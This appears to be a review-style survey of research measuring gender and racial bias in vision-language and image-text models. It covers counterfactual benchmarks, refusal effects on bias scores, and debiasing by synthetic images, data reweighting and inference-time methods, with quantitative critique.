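A conversational model can output inferences about a person, while a search model can only rank pictures. To test such inferences, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, built PAIRS, a set of 50 scenes, each shown four times, with a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman. They generated one image of each scene with Midjourney, a commercial image generator, then used its variation command to change the person until they had four images that matched closely when checked by eye.

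The scenes are deliberately ambiguous. Someone in hospital scrubs, for example, could be a doctor or a nurse. If the picture does not show which, an unbiased model can either decline to choose or rely on some other clue and give the same answer for all four people.

Fraser and Kiritchenko tested four open models on 20 scenes that could each show either of two jobs. They asked each model to choose one, and scored the male-dominated job as 1, the female-dominated job as −1 and a refusal as 0. All four models had significantly higher average scores for men than for women. The models tended to call men in scrubs doctors and women in scrubs nurses. They also more often called men in headsets system administrators and women in headsets receptionists.

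The results for race were less consistent. Fraser and Kiritchenko asked five questions about social status for each of 20 everyday scenes. Three of the four models gave White people higher status on average, but the difference was significant for only two. All four were more likely to place White people in the suburbs and Black people in the inner city.

Ten further scenes could show either a crime or something innocent, such as a person opening a window who could be a burglar or the homeowner. Race made no significant difference when the models had to choose between the two interpretations, but differences appeared when they wrote descriptions and stories. For a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models used words about crime or prison especially often for the Black man, three did so for the White man, and none did so for the White woman. One model, mPLUG-Owl, described guns that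 were not there in pictures of Black people holding a baseball bat or wearing a ski mask.

These examples suggest that a multiple-choice question can miss a bias that free text reveals. Fraser and Kiritchenko found clear bias against Black men or women in only three of the ten scenes, so the examples don't show how common the bias is. In the ski-mask scene, another model described only the White man as a criminal.

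### Choosing between two occupations

With 50 scenes, PAIRS is too small to give reliable results for individual jobs. *GenderBias-VL* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a much larger set of 5,924 generated image pairs covering 177 occupations. Each question shows a person at work and offers two job titles, such as chief executive and executive secretary. The two occupations are similar, but in US labour statistics one is mostly male and the other mostly female. The correct title is the one the image generator was told to depict. The test measures how much the model's probability for that title changes when the person's gender changes.

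Stable Diffusion XL drew the first image in each pair and InstructPix2Pix edited it, so one image has editing flaws and the other does not. The design compensates for this by starting from men in some pairs and women in others. Let *g* be the amount by which the model's probability for the title rises when the person is a man, and let *e* be the amount by which it falls because of editing. Then

man first: *P*(man, unedited) − *P*(woman, edited) = *g* + *e*

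woman first: *P*(woman, unedited) − *P*(man, edited) = −*g* + *e*

Subtracting the second line from the first and halving the result leaves *g*. The editing flaws cancel out if their effect is the same in both directions. GenSynth lacks this safeguard because the direction of the change depends on who was in the original scene.

Changing the gender shifted the probability by 3.1 percentage points on average across 15 open models, and by 9.3 points for the 50 most affected pairs of occupations in each model. The largest shift was 37 points, when InternLM-XComposer2 chose between dentist and dental hygienist. The shifts usually matched the labour market. For individual occupations, the average correlation between a model's bias and the occupation's gender balance in the US was 0.68.

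Xiao and colleagues conclude that models become more biased as they become more capable. The five models with an accuracy above 70% had average shifts of 4.1 to 7.0 points, while the other ten had shifts of 0.2 to 4.2. But several of the weaker models were hardly using the picture. When the researchers swapped the order of the two titles, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy changed by 96 points, which means it nearly always picked the same letter. A model like that cannot respond much to gender or anything else in the image, so its low bias score is a result of its failure at the task.

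The researchers also separated the effect of the picture from the effect of words. In one version of the test, only the picture indicated gender and the question referred to "the person". In another, they greyed out the person and used a gendered word in the question. A model's biases for different occupations were similar in both versions (average correlation 0.77), but much less similar to those of its image encoder tested alone (average correlation 0.26). This suggests that a conversational model's stereotypes about jobs come largely from its language component, so correcting only the image encoder may not remove them.

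Xiao and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini Pro only on the ten pairs of occupations that had produced the most bias in open models. Both showed some bias, and Gemini Pro's was nearly three times GPT-4o's. They also mention that Howard and others have used SocialCounterfactuals on conversational models to test whether race and gender affect how toxic the generated text is and how often it contains words about competence.

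GenderBias-VL is still used to test remedies for bias. In *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal representation of a picture to suggest a person of another gender, then combined the model's predictions for the original and altered versions. This reduced the measured bias by 61% on average, with little loss of general ability.

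### Comparing faces in the same photograph

Chen and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled tests. Their FOCUS images keep the body, clothes and room of a real photograph and change mainly the face. They built a three-task benchmark, REFLECT, on these images and ran it on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, DeepSeek-VL2 and Llama 3.2 90B Vision.

In one task, the model sees two versions of a photograph and is asked which person appears to have a higher income, which appears more educated, or which it would feel more comfortable approaching for directions. Each photograph has ten versions, which form 45 pairs, so the 48 photographs give 2,160 pairs per question. Chen and colleagues asked each question about every pair twice, with the order reversed, and discarded the comparison if the model refused or changed its choice. They discarded 19.2% of the comparisons overall and 35% of those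 about approaching someone. Most of these were refusals.

The models preferred men on income and women on safety. On education, GPT-5 and Gemini tended to prefer men, while the other models gave mixed results. Stereotypes of men as better paid and women as less threatening would explain the reversal between income and safety, which a general preference for one gender would not. Race also mattered. Black women lost nearly all their income comparisons in several models, and White men won most of theirs.

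The preferences were also consistent. Averaged over all 45 pairings of groups, the favoured group won 88% to 93% of income comparisons and 68% to 79% of safety comparisons, depending on the model. But these percentages do not measure the size of the estimated difference. A model can choose the same person every time even if the estimated incomes differ by only one dollar.

The wording of the prompt also matters, because it told the model to "approximate how people in society might intuitively judge others", even if those judgements were stereotypes. A model could follow this instruction without using the same stereotypes in other tasks. The results are therefore good evidence that the models have learned the stereotypes and can apply them to a face, but weaker evidence of what the models do when nobody asks for a stereotype.

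### Salaries with and without a biography

Another REFLECT task shows the model one version at a time and asks it to pick a salary bracket or education level from appearance alone. Every model with usable results gave men higher salaries on average, with the largest gap for GPT-5. On education, GPT-5 slightly favoured women, although it had tended to choose men as more educated when shown two people side by side. A model's apparent bias can therefore reverse depending on whether it judges people singly or in pairs, even when the images and the attribute stay the same.

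Chen and colleagues checked how much these results depended on the particular photographs. When they resampled the photographs, only one of eight average gender gaps was clearly different from zero, and four of eight race gaps were. They got more stable results by measuring how far each group's answers differed from the overall distribution. But chance differences increase this measure, just as they increase MaxSkew.

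The choice of image editor affected the direction of some gaps. For the salary question, GPT-5's gender gap had the same sign with both editors in all six occupations. Gemini's had the same sign in only three, the number expected by chance.

Men received higher salaries both in the half of the images where the face matched the body's gender and in the half where it didn't, and the gap was about a third larger in the mismatched half. Splitting the set this way breaks up the pairs, because the men and women in each half come from different photographs. But the men in the mismatched half received higher salaries even though their bodies and clothes came from photographs of women, so the body and clothes alone can't explain the gap.

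Fixing the scene reduced the differences between groups. Chen and colleagues gave Gemini the same salary question with the VisBias photographs, which show different people in different settings. On their measure, the men's answers differed from the overall distribution by 11.7 with VisBias and 4.7 with FOCUS, and the women's by 7.5 and 4.2. This supports the view that scenes and clothes contribute to the bias scores on ordinary photographs, though the two sets also differ in occupations and number of photographs. For education, the differences for some racial groups were larger with FOCUS.

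In the remaining task, which is closer to a real decision, the model plays a hiring manager and recommends a salary after seeing a job title, a portrait and a short biography without names or gendered pronouns. Combining 80 portraits with 50 biographies gave 4,000 cases for each of six occupations.

The models relied less on the face when they had a biography. None of the three models with reported results showed a significant overall difference between men and women (*p* = 0.35 for GPT-5, 0.13 for Llama and 0.08 for Gemini). Llama's results differed significantly by race. GPT-5's difference by race was close to significant (*p* = 0.055), and Gemini's was not significant.

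Chen and colleagues point out that gaps in opposite directions can cancel out across occupations. This may explain some of the results for Gemini, which had significant gender differences for cooks and lawyers. It explains little about GPT-5, for which one of 18 tests, covering race, gender and their combination in each occupation, was significant at the 5% level, about as many as expected by chance. The researchers say that disparities persist under strict control, but their significance tests do not establish this for GPT-5's salary recommendations. A few very high salaries can, however, hide a real difference.

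### Models that refuse to answer

Tests that ask about a person's job or status work only if the model answers. In Fraser and Kiritchenko's experiments, the four open models refused less than 20% of the time in most cases. When Hirota and colleagues tried a sample of prompts from PAIRS on newer models in 2026, GPT-5 gave no usable answer to 52% of them and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 81%. Among open models, the rate was 35% for Qwen2.5-VL, 41% for Gemma 3 and 61% for InternVL3.5.

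The meaning of a bias score then depends on how researchers treat the refusals. Suppose a model refuses half the time and otherwise always calls men doctors (scored 1) and women nurses (scored −1). If a refusal counts as 0, as in PAIRS, the average is 0.5 for men and −0.5 for women, half the difference seen by users who get an answer. Discarding the refusals restores the full difference but hides how often the model refuses. It can also distort the comparison if the model refuses more often for some groups. In REFLECT's safety question, the share of comparisons left after discarding refusals varied by about 11% between races.

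Refusals also depend on the wording. GPT-5 refused about half of the PAIRS prompts, but it answered most of the questions in REFLECT, where the prompt for comparing two faces described an academic study of stereotypes. A model that often refuses in one test may therefore still answer a similar question in real use.

Hirota and colleagues avoid the problem by presenting the face as the user's own and giving the model a task unrelated to it, as described earlier. The stories varied with the user's apparent race as well as gender. GPT-5 had the lowest racial score for stories, at 16.8 on the 0-to-100 scale, and InternVL3.5-38B had the highest, at 27.8.

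The story scores probably overstate the bias. Each score is an average over all the jobs and other traits that appear in the stories, and a job that appears only once always scores 100 because only one group has it. Unless the researchers left out rare jobs, a model that writes more varied stories will seem more biased.

They also asked the models to explain technical terms, and had a language model judge which explanations used the most jargon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to give White users harder explanations of physics terms. Models' scores on different tasks were only weakly correlated, with coefficients between −0.11 and 0.21. Harmless tasks therefore can't simply replace the questions that models refuse, since a low score for stories does not show that a model would judge a job applicant fairly.

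This method uses photographs of different people, with race and age balanced across the groups, rather than edited pairs. The models Chen and colleagues tested with edited pairs all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are not a reliable guide to current models.

### From a changed answer to harm in use

A contrast set can show that changing the person changes a model's output, but this takes more than one pair because models also respond to changes that should not matter. When Chen and colleagues flipped their images left to right, the salary answer changed for 18% of them and the education answer for 9%. A different answer for the male and female versions of one photograph may be no more meaningful than those changes. To show an effect of the person, answers must shift in a consistent direction over many pairs, and by more than they would after a neutral edit such as mirroring.

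A consistent response may still have little effect in practice. In GenSynth, each image has a nearly identical counterpart, so a very slight preference for men can decide which of the two ranks higher. Pictures of skateboarders in an ordinary photo collection differ in many ways, so the same preference may rarely change their order in a search. The salary task suggests something similar for conversational models, since the face mattered less when the model also had a biography.

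The tests can also miss harm, because they remove the effect of the scene. If a collection's photographs of surgeons mostly show men, a search for surgeons will return mostly men even if the model ignores gender. That model would get a perfect score on a contrast set, although the user would still see few women. Estimating the harm requires knowing which pictures are in the collection, what people search for, and how they use the results.

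## Retraining models on balanced synthetic data

In a training set that shows every scene with both genders, ties are not correlated with men or kitchens with women, so a model trained on it should not learn those associations. Researchers have retrained object classifiers, captioners and search models on such sets, and most scored better on bias tests. The size of the improvement depends on the test, and several of the search models became noticeably worse at recognising ordinary objects.

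### Object classifiers

Hirota and colleagues trained classifiers to list 51 kinds of object, using 28,487 COCO photographs whose captions mention gender, and tested them on 13,487 real photographs. They repeated the training with their augmented set, which mixes real and generated people, and with their fully synthetic set. For comparison, they also tried over-sampling, which repeats photographs until each object appears equally often with men and women, and sub-sampling, which discards photographs to the same end. These are the averages over five training runs for one of the classifiers, ResNet-50:

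| Training method | Precision | Man-to-woman ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Over-sampling | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Sub-sampling | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Adversarial | 63.3 | not applicable | 3.3 |
| Augmented set | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Fully synthetic set | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

Precision here is mean average precision, which reaches 100 if the model ranks every photograph containing an object above every photograph without it. The fully synthetic set brought the ratio close to the ideal of 1 and lowered precision by only 0.4 points. Sub-sampling lowered precision by 8.1 points and hardly reduced leakage. Hirota and colleagues suggest that a smaller, less varied training set forces the model to rely more on the remaining cues.

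The fully synthetic set looks better when judged by the ratio than by leakage. Sub-sampling and the fully synthetic set both show the model about as many men as women, so the model should be less likely to guess "man" when a mask hides the person's gender. Equal numbers alone can therefore lower the ratio, which may explain why it fell to 2.0 with sub-sampling. Leakage depends on which objects the model predicts, and 56% of it remained after training on the fully synthetic set. Some of the remaining leakage may come from inside the edited region. When the generator replaces a man wearing a tie with a woman, it may leave out the tie, although the photograph's label still includes "tie".

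Adversarial training had the lowest leakage. In this method, a second network predicts the person's gender from the classifier's internal representation, and the classifier is trained to make that prediction fail. This lowered precision by 3.1 points for ResNet-50 and by 6.7 for ConvNeXt-B, the most accurate of the three classifiers. Hirota and colleagues think that the method also removes information about objects. The fully synthetic set reduced leakage less, but with a much smaller loss of precision. It cut leakage from 14.3 to 8.4 for Swin-T and from 18.2 to 8.2 for ConvNeXt-B, and neither classifier lost a full point of precision.

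Leakage fell less on OpenImages (16–23%) than on COCO (41–55%), and simpler methods reduced it more for two of the three classifiers. Giving more weight to under-represented examples brought ResNet-50's leakage down to 13.1, against 14.6 for the fully synthetic set, and over-sampling brought Swin-T's down to 16.1, against 17.6. One possible reason for the weaker results on OpenImages is that many of the 126 labels in the experiment are for things people wear, such as suits, dresses, jeans and fedoras. When the generator replaces a person, it replaces their clothes too, so it can bring back the associations the method is meant to remove.

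Synthetic images have an advantage over resampling when the attribute is unlabelled. Over-sampling by skin tone requires skin-tone labels for everyone in the training set, which COCO does not include. Hirota and colleagues instead generated a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned person for every scene. Skin-tone leakage fell from 3.2 to 2.3 for ResNet-50, from 7.1 to 3.7 for Swin-T and from 7.2 to 5.9 for ConvNeXt-B, while precision fell by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

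### Captioners

The same experiment with captioners included LIBRA, which corrects captions instead of changing the images. LIBRA trains a second model to restore original captions from deliberately stereotyped versions. That model can then revise any captioner's output. In the table below, LIC measures leakage in captions.

| Training method | LIC, ClipCap | LIC, BLIP-2 | LIC, Transformer | Ratio, ClipCap | Ratio, BLIP-2 | Ratio, Transformer |
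|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Over-sampling | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Sub-sampling | 4.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| LIBRA | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Augmented set | 1.7 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Fully synthetic set | 0.3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The fully synthetic set gave the lowest LIC for ClipCap and the Transformer, but LIBRA did better for BLIP-2 (1.9 against 2.5). LIBRA also raised the ratio for all three captioners, so they wrote about men even more often when the person was hidden. A method can therefore remove stereotyped wording from captions and still strengthen the default assumption that a person is a man.

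Both kinds of resampling made ClipCap's LIC worse. The augmented set did worse than the fully synthetic one on both measures for every captioner, probably because the models learned to associate the generator's traces with women. Caption quality fell slightly with the fully synthetic set. METEOR, which measures how closely captions match human-written ones, dropped by 0.6 points for ClipCap, 0.2 for BLIP-2 and 1.2 for the Transformer.

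For skin tone, LIC fell by less than a point for each captioner, and for BLIP-2 it fell only from 2.2 to 2.0. Hirota and colleagues report averages without the spread between training runs, so a change that small may be due to chance.

### Search models

Retraining CLIP is a different problem because the model has already learned from hundreds of millions of image-text pairs, and researchers usually have the resources for only a short extra round of training, called fine-tuning. Howard and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, ALIP and FLAVA on SocialCounterfactuals, their dataset of generated images of people at work. They held out all the images for 20% of the occupations for testing.

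Because each occupation appears with every combination of race and gender, the word "doctor" in a caption does not help predict either attribute. On the unseen occupations, the average race-gender MaxSkew@12 fell from 1.02 to 0.77 for CLIP, from 1.40 to 1.16 for ALIP and from 0.98 to 0.79 for FLAVA.

After retraining, CLIP's score corresponds to about 2.2 images of the most common combination among the first 12 results. Its earlier score corresponded to 2.8, which was no better than chance. A model can score below the chance level here only by ranking images from the same matched set close together. Across roughly 50 unseen occupations, a difference of this size is very unlikely to be luck. ALIP still scored above the chance level, and so worse than chance, after training.

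Abdel Magid and colleagues used neutral captions and added a second term to the training objective. In each batch, they took 512 captions and three images for each, showing different people in the same scene. For two images *i* and *j* of the same scene, with embeddings *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ, the extra term is

loss(*i*, *j*) = −log [ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₖ / τ) ]

Here the sum is over all the other images in the batch, and τ is a learned scale factor. This has the same form as CLIP's own loss, but it compares images with images instead of images with captions. The loss falls when the embeddings of the three chefs in one kitchen move closer together and away from the embeddings of other scenes. The total is a weighted sum:

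total loss = β₁ · CLIP loss + β₀ · counterfactual loss

Training on the images reduced skew more than adding the extra loss term did. The original CLIP had a MaxSkew for race of 0.46 on PATA, a collection of real photographs. Retraining with CLIP's ordinary loss alone (β₀ = 0) lowered it to 0.41, and adding the counterfactual loss at equal weight lowered it only slightly further, to 0.39. MaxSkew for race on FairFace also fell steadily, from 0.30 to 0.25, as the number of images of professions grew from 25,000 to 100,000. For gender, it stayed at 0.17 up to 75,000 images and then dropped to 0.13.

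FairFace's cropped faces contain nothing relevant to a search for "flight attendant", so a fair model should return an even mix. Abdel Magid and colleagues report that their fairness scores improved by 40% to 66%, but that range matches only their FairFace results with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. With ViT-B/32, which divides pictures into larger patches, the FairFace scores improved by 27% to 50%. On PATA, scores improved by 0% to 28%.

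The FairFace result is still solid. ViT-B/16's gender MaxSkew over the first 1,000 results fell from 0.26 to 0.13, meaning the more common gender's share fell from about 65% to 57%. A random ranking would score only about 0.03 over that many results, so chance explains little of either figure.

### The cost in accuracy

Retraining on generated images of people made CLIP worse at naming objects. The usual test is ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. CLIP classifies these photographs without special training, by choosing the category name whose embedding is closest to the picture's. The table shows accuracy before and after several kinds of training, including training on COCO-Counterfactuals, for which Le and colleagues changed one noun in a caption and generated a matching pair of images.

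| Training data | Real images in the mix | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialCounterfactuals | None | 59.3 | 55.4 |
| Inpainted people, ViT-B/32 | None | 63 | 55 |
| Inpainted people, ViT-B/16 | None | 68 | 61 |
| COCO-Counterfactuals | 50% | 59.3 | 59.7 |
| COCO-Counterfactuals | 33% | 59.3 | 58.9 |

Howard and colleagues report a loss of nearly four percentage points, which they describe as minor, and note that they did not tune the training to avoid it. CLIP also lost two to four points on three other collections of object photographs. The models trained by Abdel Magid and colleagues lost seven and eight points on ImageNet, though the researchers describe performance on other tasks as similar. Performance fell much less when these models searched ordinary captioned photographs. On Flickr30K, the share of searches with a correct result in the top five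 was unchanged for one model and fell by one point for the other.

Their figures already include a measure to limit the damage. The researchers averaged the retrained model with the original, parameter by parameter:

θ = (1 − α) · θ(original CLIP) + α · θ(retrained CLIP)

Here θ stands for all the numbers that make up a model. With α = 0, the result is the original model, and with α = 1 it is the retrained one. The table shows α = 0.5. Bias fell steadily as α rose, while ImageNet accuracy improved slightly up to an α of about 0.2 and Flickr30K results improved up to about 0.45. A developer can therefore reduce bias somewhat without losing accuracy, but the larger reductions that the researchers report come at values of α where ImageNet accuracy is already falling.

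The counterfactual loss rewards the model for giving a male and a female doctor nearly the same embedding, so a model that fully succeeded could no longer find "a female doctor" when someone searched for one. Blending should also preserve some of this ability, because it keeps part of the original model.

The results for COCO-Counterfactuals suggest that synthetic images do not reduce accuracy by themselves. Le and colleagues' mixtures include real COCO photographs and cover many subjects, from food to furniture, while SocialCounterfactuals shows only people at work. Howard and colleagues propose mixing in real data as a remedy. But if the real photographs show more men than women, the mixture will have the same weakness as Hirota and colleagues' augmented set. Real photographs without people might avoid this problem, since they would help preserve the model's ability to recognize objects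 without linking real images to one gender.

### Reweighting real data at pretraining scale

Balancing the original training data would remove the need for extra training on a narrow set. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested this by training more than 150 models, each on a billion image-text pairs from WebLI, Google's web-scraped collection. They did not generate any images. Their algorithm gives each pair a weight *q* between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping it. It chooses the weights so that, for every group and every occupation, two averages over the data are close to zero:

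average of *q* · (*s* − π) ≈ 0

average of *q* · (*s* − π) · *y* ≈ 0

Here *s* is 1 if the pair shows a member of the group and 0 otherwise, π is the group's target share, and *y* is 1 if the pair concerns the occupation. The first condition corrects representation bias (the group's overall share), and the second corrects association bias (its link with the occupation). Suppose a collection has 80 pairs showing male pilots and 20 showing female pilots, and the target is one half. If the algorithm keeps all the pairs showing women, it must give those showing men a weight of 0.25, which leaves about 20 of each. For all of WebLI, the researchers could satisfy the conditions while keeping 90% of the data.

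They measured representation bias in the trained models by comparing the average probabilities assigned to "man" and "woman" across 8,000 ImageNet photographs. A model should favour neither when a picture contains no evidence of gender. Balancing the training data reduced the imbalance. Even when only the last 10% of training used balanced data, the model's preference largely reflected that data. Likewise, a model that began with balanced data and ended with the original data soon picked up the imbalance again.

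Association bias changed much more slowly. It depended on how much of the training used balanced data, and little on whether that data came at the beginning or the end. This suggests that short rounds of retraining on contrast sets may do little to break links between groups and occupations or activities, which is their main purpose. However, a matched set removes such links more thoroughly than resampled web data does, so it may work faster.

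Also balancing gender against intermediate concepts, such as "computer" and "briefcase", reduced representation bias but made association bias worse. The researchers think the added constraints competed with the occupation constraints.

Models trained on the balanced data still distinguished men from women about as well as the others did on three collections of photographs of people. They were better at classifying objects but worse at matching photographs to captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced both effects to the removal, during balancing, of some of the image-text pairs that show people. People rarely appear in tests like ImageNet but appear in more than 40% of COCO. The opposite may have happened to the search models that were retrained only on generated images of people and then lost accuracy on objects.

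Better data and a newer model design removed this trade-off. The researchers trained SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, on 10 billion examples after discarding pairs whose text did not match the image. With balancing, ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and accuracy in matching COCO photographs to captions rose from 86.0% to 87.1%.

The remaining bias was large. To measure it, the researchers showed SigLIP one man and one woman and asked which had a given occupation. For the most biased occupation, the difference between how often the model chose each gender fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on FairFace, meaning it chose the favoured gender about 65% of the time instead of 69%. On a collection of fuller scenes, the difference fell from 28.4 to 20.5 points. The researchers conclude that balancing helps but is not enough for fair behaviour, and recommend combining it with other methods.

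### Changing the examples in a prompt

Retraining is harder to justify for conversational models, which are much larger than CLIP. Some of the newest research therefore leaves the model unchanged and alters what it processes at inference time. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) studies prompts that place a few captioned example images before the image to be described. These examples show the model the desired style without training, but they can also affect how it treats men and women.

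The researchers compared error rates for photographs of men and women, counting a caption as wrong if it gave the wrong gender. With no examples, Phi-3.5-vision had almost equal error rates for both. Its error rate was 1.9 percentage points higher for women when it was given eight examples that all showed men, and 2.1 points higher for men when all eight showed women. The effect was far stronger when models had to choose between "his" and "her" in a sentence about someone's job. With eight examples of women, MiniCPM's gap went from 27.5 points in favour of men to 27.2 points in favour of women. When the models answered questions that did not involve gender, the examples made no real difference to the gap.

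To reduce the effect in captioning, Xiang and colleagues replaced the example photographs with images that FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated from the same captions. They counted only captions that mentioned gender, because most of the models mentioned it less often when the examples were synthetic. In every setting, the gap narrowed for three of the four models, though not always the same three. The largest reduction was 0.9 points, for Phi-3.5-vision with eight examples of women, and most were below 0.4.

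These reductions are small compared with the variation between runs. When the researchers repeated the test of Phi-3.5-vision with different real photographs of men as examples, its gap had a standard deviation of about one point. Each prompt also still showed only men or only women, so the generated images were not a contrast set. Alternating real photographs of men and women is simpler and left Phi-3.5-vision with a gap of 0.75 points.

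### Counterfactuals inside the model

Xiao and colleagues argue against retraining on the grounds that it needs carefully prepared data and a great deal of computing power. Their method, Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding, makes the counterfactual inside the model, so no one has to generate an image. They begin with 1,000 photographs of people from each group and record the list of numbers that represents each photograph at every layer of the model's image-processing part. A simple classifier then finds the direction in this space that best separates, for example, women from men. When someone submits a new picture, the method shifts its representation along that direction:

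*h*(new) = *h* − α · *P* · σ · *d*

Here *h* is the original representation, *d* is the direction, and *P* is the classifier's prediction of the person's gender, which ensures that the shift goes towards the other gender. The factor σ adjusts for the range of values at that layer, and α sets the strength of the shift.

The language component then processes both versions of the picture. For each word of the answer, the method finds the layer where the two versions' predictions differ most and combines the predictions from that layer. It gives more weight to the more certain prediction and excludes words that seemed implausible for the original picture. If the most likely answer is "chief executive" for one version and "executive secretary" for the other, the combined prediction will lie between them.

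On the ten most biased pairs of occupations in GenderBias-VL, which uses generated images, Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding lowered the bias score from 23.2 to 7.9 for LLaVA-1.5, from 15.7 to 4.1 for Qwen3-VL and from 16.2 to 9.1 for InternVL2. An existing method that removes the gender direction from the image representation lowered LLaVA-1.5's score only to 22.4. Asking the model to consider possible stereotypes before answering lowered the score to 13.6, but it also reduced accuracy by more than six percentage points, whereas Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding raised accuracy slightly.

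Retraining had mixed but small effects on general ability. On MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, Qwen3-VL lost 2.3 percentage points and the other two models lost less than half a point. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions, two models improved and one lost 0.7 points.

These results do not show that Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding is better than retraining, because Xiao and colleagues compared it only with four other methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged. Their argument about computing costs is stronger for large conversational models than for small classifiers. Hirota and colleagues had to generate their images only once, which took 72 hours on six graphics processors, an expense many laboratories can afford. Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding requires extra computation every time someone uses the model, because the language component has to process a separate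 version of the picture for each group. It also requires access to the model's internal representations, which the makers of commercial systems do not normally provide.

Another drawback is that nobody can visually inspect a counterfactual made by shifting an image's embedding. If an image editor turns a man in a suit into a woman in a cardigan, an observer can see that the clothes have changed. Shifting the embedding may also change the clothes, because the direction that separates photographs of women from photographs of men may include clothes, hair and makeup as well as gender.

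### Transfer to real photographs and new subjects

A model that is unbiased on generated images may still be biased on real photographs, and the evidence that debiasing transfers is weaker than the results on synthetic images. Howard and colleagues tested their retrained CLIP on two collections of real photographs. Its MaxSkew fell by 19% on VisoGender (from 0.269 to 0.219) and by 12% on PATA (from 0.323 to 0.283), compared with 25% on generated images of unseen occupations.

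The VisoGender result may be due to chance. The starting score of 0.269 is almost the same as the 0.27 that VisoGender reports for CLIP's top five results, where a random ranking would be expected to score 0.28. If Howard and colleagues also used the top five, CLIP had no measurable gender skew to remove, and a drop of 0.05 across 23 occupations is only about 1.6 standard errors.

On PATA, Abdel Magid and colleagues' two retrained models reduced MaxSkew for race from 0.55 to 0.41 and from 0.46 to 0.39. The expected MaxSkew is about 0.4 when 24 results are drawn at random from five equally common races, so this measure could have detected little further improvement, even though the reductions look modest as percentages. For gender, the chance level is about 0.14. One model went from 0.18 to 0.13, while the other stayed at 0.19.

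Other measures on the same photographs are evidence that some of the gain is real. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared how close CLIP placed the names of professions to pictures of men and of women. After retraining, the average difference for the 20 most biased professions fell by 55.5%, although all of these professions had appeared in the training data. The retrained model was also better at matching PATA's photographs to their descriptions. Its success rate rose by two to six percentage points for all ten combinations of race and gender, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates narrowed from eight points to six.

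Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding also worked on real photographs. On VisBias, it reduced the difference in stereotyped words between men and women by 38% on average, and on a test that uses real faces to measure racial stereotypes, it reduced bias by 48%. Xiao and colleagues chose the strength of the shift separately for each model and test, using a tenth of the test's data. A developer who does not know in advance what users will ask would have to choose one strength for everything, and may get smaller reductions.

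COCO-Counterfactuals directly compares synthetic and real training data, though for general accuracy rather than social bias. Le and colleagues retrained CLIP on 13,928 pairs, either all real or half counterfactual. The average retrieval score on Flickr30K rose from 84.1 to 89.1 in both cases, so the counterfactuals worked as well as real photographs on this test. The best score, 89.5, came from adding about 20,900 counterfactuals to the full set of real pairs. That model was trained on two and a half times as much data, and the experiment does not show whether the same number of extra real photographs would have helped as much.

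Counterfactuals had their largest advantage over real photographs when the test also consisted of counterfactuals. On held-out pairs, CLIP scored 83.1 after training on counterfactuals and 77.0 after training on an equal number of real photographs. Models trained on matched pairs evidently get better at telling such pairs apart, but this did not help on Flickr30K, where the pictures differ in many ways.

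In object recognition, the half-and-half mixture clearly beat real photographs alone on one of six datasets, CIFAR100. The mixture raised CLIP's accuracy there by 2.5 percentage points, while real photographs alone lowered it by 0.3. On each of the other five datasets, the two results were within half a point of each other. The gains seem to depend on the subjects of the edits. CIFAR100's category names matched an edited noun in 3,446 counterfactuals, whereas Food101, a dataset of dishes on which the mixture lowered accuracy by one point, had only 28 matches. Across the six datasets and three training-set sizes, the number of matches correlated with the change in accuracy at 0.52. This is weaker evidence than 18 independent measurements would provide, because each dataset counts three times.

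If debiasing follows the same pattern, a model trained on generated images of doctors and chefs should improve most on pictures of people at work. Howard and colleagues' test on unseen occupations is consistent with this, because its images showed new jobs but had the same kind of caption and came from the same generator as the training images. The test does not show that the model would also stop associating skateboards with men.

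## Checks on the synthetic images: errors, stereotypes and coverage

Results from contrast sets depend on two assumptions: each image shows the person its label describes, and nothing else in the image changes with who that person is. Checks of the images support the first assumption much better than the second.

### Whether the intended person appears

| Images | Who checked | What they checked | Before the last filter (%) | Final set (%) |
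|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenSynth | CLIP | Gender | 83.9 | 95.5 |
| SocialCounterfactuals | People | Gender, race and occupation | 90.8 | 97.5 |
| FOCUS | GPT-4o, on a sample | Gender and race | not reported | 97.9 |
| Unedited COCO photographs | CLIP | Gender | not applicable | 93.6 |

GenSynth's edited people score higher than real ones, but this does not mean they look more natural. Smith and colleagues had already used CLIP embeddings to discard edits that did not resemble the intended gender, whereas the score for real photographs covers all 11,541 candidates, including those whose edits failed. The edits may also exaggerate gender.

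They also checked whether the images still fit their captions. They placed each image among COCO's 5,000 validation photographs and had CLIP search for it using its captions. CLIP ranked the right image first in 30.9% of searches for the originals, 22.4% for the unfiltered edits and 29.2% for the filtered edits.

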